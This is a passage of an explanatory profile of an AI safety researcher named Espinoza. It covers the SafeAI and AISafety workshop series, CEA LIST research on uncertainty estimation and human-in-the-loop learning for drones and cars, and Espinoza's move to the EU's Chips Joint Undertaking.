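| 2020 | New York | With IJCAI 2020, postponed to January 2021 | First in both |
| 2021 | Online | Online | First in both |
| 2022 | Online | Vienna | Fifth in both |
| 2023 | Washington | Macao, jointly with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning | Fifth, AISafety only |
| 2024 | No edition listed | Jeju, South Korea | Fifth |

*The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the workshop, has eight authors, and Espinoza is not among them. Theodorou, who co-organised the first WAISE, had joined the group by then.

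AISafety 2024 was small, with 11 submissions, of which the committee accepted 8 (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*). SafeAI was more selective in 2021, when it accepted 13 full papers from 44 submissions. The two workshops belonged to different conferences, so the lower number of submissions in 2024 doesn't establish a decline.

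The subject had also changed. The organisers of AISafety 2024 warned in their call for papers of harmful or untruthful responses from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One session included a paper on detecting text written by AI. Large language models are not built for a single application, which made it harder to postpone work on general systems, as some at the Landscape meeting had wanted to do. The programme still covered certification, with a keynote by Konstantin Dmitriev on aviation rules for machine learning and a case study that followed the certification process from start to finish.

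Both series then appear to have stopped. SafeAI is not on the AAAI workshop lists for 2024 (Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues), 2025 (AAAI, 2024) or 2026 (AIhub). SafeAI's website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still shows the deadlines for the 2023 edition. AISafety is not on IJCAI's list of 2025 workshops in Montreal or its list for 2026. The organisers have not published a reason.

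Both conferences still covered AI safety. AAAI's 2025 programme included a workshop on datasets and evaluators for AI safety and a special track on alignment, and IJCAI's 2026 programme included workshops on safe AI agents and safe "physical AI". It is hard to tell whether SafeAI and AISafety contributed to this.

The eighth edition of WAISE, the oldest of the three series, took place in Stockholm on 9 September 2025, according to *European research and innovation projects* (2025), a publication record from the Austrian Institute of Technology. SAFECOMP listed the ninth for its 2026 conference in València.

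## Research on learned components and the move to an EU funding body, 2020 onwards

Alongside the workshops, Espinoza co-authored papers at CEA LIST in two lines of research on the safety of learned components. One, with Fabio Arnez, Ansgar Radermacher and François Terrier, covered estimating how uncertain a neural network's output is and passing that estimate to the rest of the system. The other, with Prajit Rajendran, Agnès Delaborde and Chokri Mraidha, covered having people guide or interrupt a system while it learns. Delaborde worked at LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, and the other co-authors worked at CEA LIST. Papers from both lines continued to appear after Espinoza had left for an EU funding body.

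### Two kinds of uncertainty

A neural network produces an answer for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. Image classifiers usually attach a score that looks like a probability, but a wrong answer can still score 99%. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) reviewed methods that might give self-driving cars a more reliable estimate of uncertainty.

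They separated two sources of uncertainty. Noise in the data comes from the sensor and the scene, as when a grainy picture leaves the distance to an obstacle unclear. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, as when a network trained on sunny roads has to work in snow. More training data can reduce model uncertainty but not noise from the sensor and the scene.

An engineer can estimate both with a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Each network predicts a value and a variance, which measures how widely the true value may scatter around the prediction. The networks' predictions tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

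Suppose three networks predict speeds of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 m/s for a drone, each with a variance of 0.01. The average speed is 1.2 m/s, and the noise in the data is the average variance, 0.01. The model uncertainty is the spread of the three predictions:

((1.0 − 1.2)² + (1.2 − 1.2)² + (1.4 − 1.2)²) / 3 ≈ 0.027

The total variance is therefore 0.037, or a typical error of about 0.19 m/s. An engineer with only one of the networks would have estimated 0.1 m/s. If more training brought all three predictions to 1.2, the total variance would fall to 0.01, and reducing it further would require a better sensor. The method can't detect an error that all the networks share.

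Arnez and colleagues rated a dozen methods, drawing on other teams' experiments. One criterion was calibration, or how well stated confidence matches results. If a method is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 predictions it makes with 90% confidence should be right. The table gives their ratings for three methods.

| Method | How it works | Calibration | Computing load | Memory use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
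| Deep ensemble | Several networks each make a prediction | Good | High | High |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network runs several times, with different parts switched off at random | Fair | Fair | Low |
| Mixture density network | One network runs once and gives several possible answers with weights | Bad | Low | Low |

They called deep ensembles a "gold-standard" for many driving tasks, but an ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one, which may make it too slow for a real-time embedded system. They also warned that engineers who calibrate a network on familiar data can't rely on its confidence when conditions change.

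### Passing uncertainty through a drone

A drone's software has several components that run in sequence. If a perception network passes on only its best estimate of an obstacle's position, the control network cannot account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

In *Improving Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Aerial Navigation*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2021) tested a way to pass a perception network's uncertainty on to the networks that control a drone. The perception network turned each camera image into a range of possible descriptions of the scene. The researchers drew one, three or five samples from that range, fed each to an ensemble of five control networks and averaged the resulting velocities. In their simulation, the drone flew up to four laps of a circular track with eight gates, for a maximum of 32 gates.

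Every version passed all 32 gates when they were evenly placed. The researchers then shifted the gates at random to create views unlike the training images. On the most irregular tracks, a single control network passed 7 gates on average. The ensemble passed 10 with one sample and 17 with five, so most of the improvement came from the extra samples.

The authors described these as early experiments and did not state how many flights each average covered. They also cautioned that sampling could be too slow for real-time use. Even with five samples and five networks, the system must make 25 control predictions for every picture.

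In their next study, *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (2023; presented at a conference in 2022), Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues also accounted for the perception network's own model uncertainty. The perception network processed each image 32 times with Monte Carlo dropout, and five control networks processed each result, giving 160 predictions per image. The researchers flew each version three times on each of 12 tracks, six of which were more irregular than the others.

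The full method passed an average of 19.77 gates on the easier tracks and 9.22 on the harder ones. A version with the same control ensemble but no dropout passed 17.67 and 6.0. The authors called the difference "not significant" and reported no statistical test. The full method was less well calibrated, which they attributed to the fact that the control networks had not been trained on such varied inputs.

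Arnez, Radermacher and Espinoza (2022) suspected that averaging the predictions wasted the extra information. When two gates are in view, some predictions may steer the drone left and others right, and their average sends it between the gates. In *Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation*, they therefore used the predictions of only one control network, roughly the one whose output varied least between samples. The average gate counts rose to 28.88 and 23.05.

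That is a large gain, but the new rule also used the lowest forward speed among the predictions. A slower drone has more time to correct its course, and the authors did not test the two changes separately. All the flights were simulated, on variations of the track used for training.

#### From uncertainty to a decision

The conference paper also considered how a drone could use these estimates to stay safe. An alarm that goes off above a fixed level of uncertainty would not be enough, because the levels for ordinary and risky views overlapped. Arnez and colleagues proposed three stages instead:

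1. Monitors check the sensors, the networks' predictions and the surroundings.
2. A Bayesian network, a model of how causes combine to produce events, estimates the probability of each critical event. Experts supply the causal links and data supply the probabilities. The system then works out the risk from the probability and the severity of the event.
3. A decision module chooses a behaviour to suit the risk, such as searching for a gate when none is in view.

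The second stage borrows from traditional safety engineering, where experts already trace how faults lead to accidents. The authors did not build or test the framework, leaving both to future work.

Later research supports the use of ensembles more clearly than it supports this particular design. A French thesis on measuring nanoparticles, summarised in a *PhD abstract* on the French metrology website, calls deep ensembles "currently the standard". *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a large study of drone safety violations, described the link between uncertainty and danger as still unclear. Its method looks for inconsistent control signals, which an engineer can do without access to a network's internals. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined three warning signs into a risk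 score that changes how a car drives. The idea is similar to the 2022 proposal, though the score is built differently.

### Learning with human help

The work with Rajendran began with a 2021 review of ways to involve people in training. The group then studied safe exploration for cars that learn by trial and error. Safe exploration had been one of the topics in Espinoza's first call for workshop papers.

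Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Safe Exploration through Anomaly Prediction and Intervention*, proposed a method that starts from recorded driving. Software picks out unusual examples, and a person sorts them into correct and erroneous ones. An emergency stop for a child is unusual but correct, while cutting in front of a lorry is an error. The correct examples help train the driving policy, the rule by which the car chooses its actions. The errors help train a predictor of future trouble, together with a model of how the surroundings change.

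The car then begins to explore. The group's slides show three ways to use the predictor:

- **Safe self-exploration:** The car takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.
- **Learning from intervention:** The car follows its own policy, but a human or other trusted driver can step in.
- **Joint execution:** The system hands control to whichever of the car and the trusted driver has the lower predicted risk.

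This was a position paper, and the slides list criteria for an evaluation, including safety and user trust, but no results. The proposal depends on the predictor detecting dangers that may not resemble the recorded errors, and on someone being able to take over in time. Timely takeover was also a difficulty in the controllability research at Tecnalia.

Other teams developed similar ideas into working methods. In *Look Before You Leap* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained an ensemble to imitate people's decisions to block an action. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a robot system that predicts failures by simulating what will happen next and learns from human interventions without having to fail first.

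### Confident mistakes

A monitor that flags only low-confidence predictions will miss a network's confident mistakes. Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues (2023) called these mistakes "unknown unknowns" in *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning*. Their system flags an image when the network is confident about it but the image is unlike the training data.

The rule uses two measures from active learning, which saves effort by having people label only some of the data. One is entropy, which is low when the network puts most of its probability on one answer. The other is the distance between the picture's features and the average of the training pictures. The system flags a picture when its entropy is below one threshold and its distance is above another.

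The researchers trained a network to sort pictures into 15 classes, using up to 4,000 labelled examples. They then tried the rule on 759 pictures from ImageNet-A, a collection chosen to be hard for such networks to classify. The version trained on randomly selected pictures correctly classified 51.6% of ordinary validation pictures but 11.8% of the ImageNet-A pictures. The rule flagged 122 of the 759, while two established methods of finding anomalies flagged 33 and 23.

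The researchers did not report how often the rule flagged ordinary pictures, which is a serious gap in the comparison because a rule that flagged everything would have scored 759 out of 759. The best result also came from the loosest pair of thresholds they tried. The strictest pair still flagged more pictures than either older method, but without a false-alarm rate, readers cannot tell which was more useful. The researchers also counted every flagged picture as a success, although the network had classified about 90 of the 759 correctly.

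Even at its best, the rule missed 84% of the pictures, so a safety-critical system could not rely on it alone. Research on the wider problem has continued. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Filtering and Data Discovery Active Learning* (2025), for example, presents a method that filters out unfamiliar data while choosing what people should label, and reports that it is more accurate and less complex than competing methods.

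Four of the papers from the two lines, including the one on unknown unknowns, appeared in workshop proceedings that Espinoza co-edited, and it is unclear who handled their review. It is also unclear whether Espinoza supervised any of the junior researchers. Arnez did doctoral research on uncertainty in neural networks at CEA LIST and has a doctorate from Paris-Saclay University, but Arnez's online biography does not include a supervisor's name. Arnez later joined Espinoza as an editor of AISafety 2024, according to dblp.

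### The move to Brussels

The workshops list Espinoza at CEA LIST in February 2021 and at the ECSEL Joint Undertaking in February 2022, so Espinoza probably moved between those dates. The slides on safe exploration, dated 1 March 2022, still list CEA as Espinoza's affiliation, perhaps because the research was done there. The affiliation is the KDT Joint Undertaking in Brussels in papers from June 2022 and August 2023, and the Chips Joint Undertaking at AISafety 2024.

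The later name changes are not evidence that Espinoza changed jobs, because each body succeeded the one before. ECSEL funded research on electronic components and systems, including AMASS, the certification project Espinoza had managed at Tecnalia, and COMP4DRONES, which paid for the uncertainty studies. An EU regulation of November 2021 set up KDT (Key Digital Technologies) as ECSEL's successor. Another, in July 2023, turned KDT into the Chips JU, which took over KDT's ongoing projects.

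The Chips JU funds research and innovation in electronic components and systems, as its predecessors did, but its programme also includes the Chips for Europe Initiative, which builds up Europe's capacity to design and make chips. The European Union's *Chips Joint Undertaking* profile lists 31 participating states and three industry associations, AENEAS, EPoSS and INSIDE, as members alongside the EU.

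It is unclear what Espinoza's exact title and duties at the body are, or whether Espinoza has given public talks in the post. A Chips JU vacancy notice for a programme officer gives an idea of the work there. The officer carries out the body's work plan and manages a portfolio of projects from planning to closure, and may follow several unrelated technologies at once. The officer monitors whether each project is delivering the promised results, while the project's researchers design methods, test them and publish the results. Espinoza had been subject to such monitoring as manager of AMASS.

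In November 2025, a message about the chip industry fair *SEMICON Europa 2025* on the mailing list of the photonics project Pixeurope listed Espinoza's affiliation as the Chips JU. This is the latest dated evidence of Espinoza's position.

The body's recent funding for AI has more to do with hardware and engineering tools than with the questions in Espinoza's research. The executive director, Kinaret (2026), announced €200 million of EU money for that year's research and innovation in electronic components and systems. The calls included AI-assisted tools for software-defined vehicles, whose functions depend largely on software that the maker can update. A call for AI chips, under the Chips for Europe Initiative, was awaiting approval in February. None of the listed topics was specifically about AI safety, although applicants could propose their own subjects under the open calls. It is not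 known whether Espinoza helped choose the topics.
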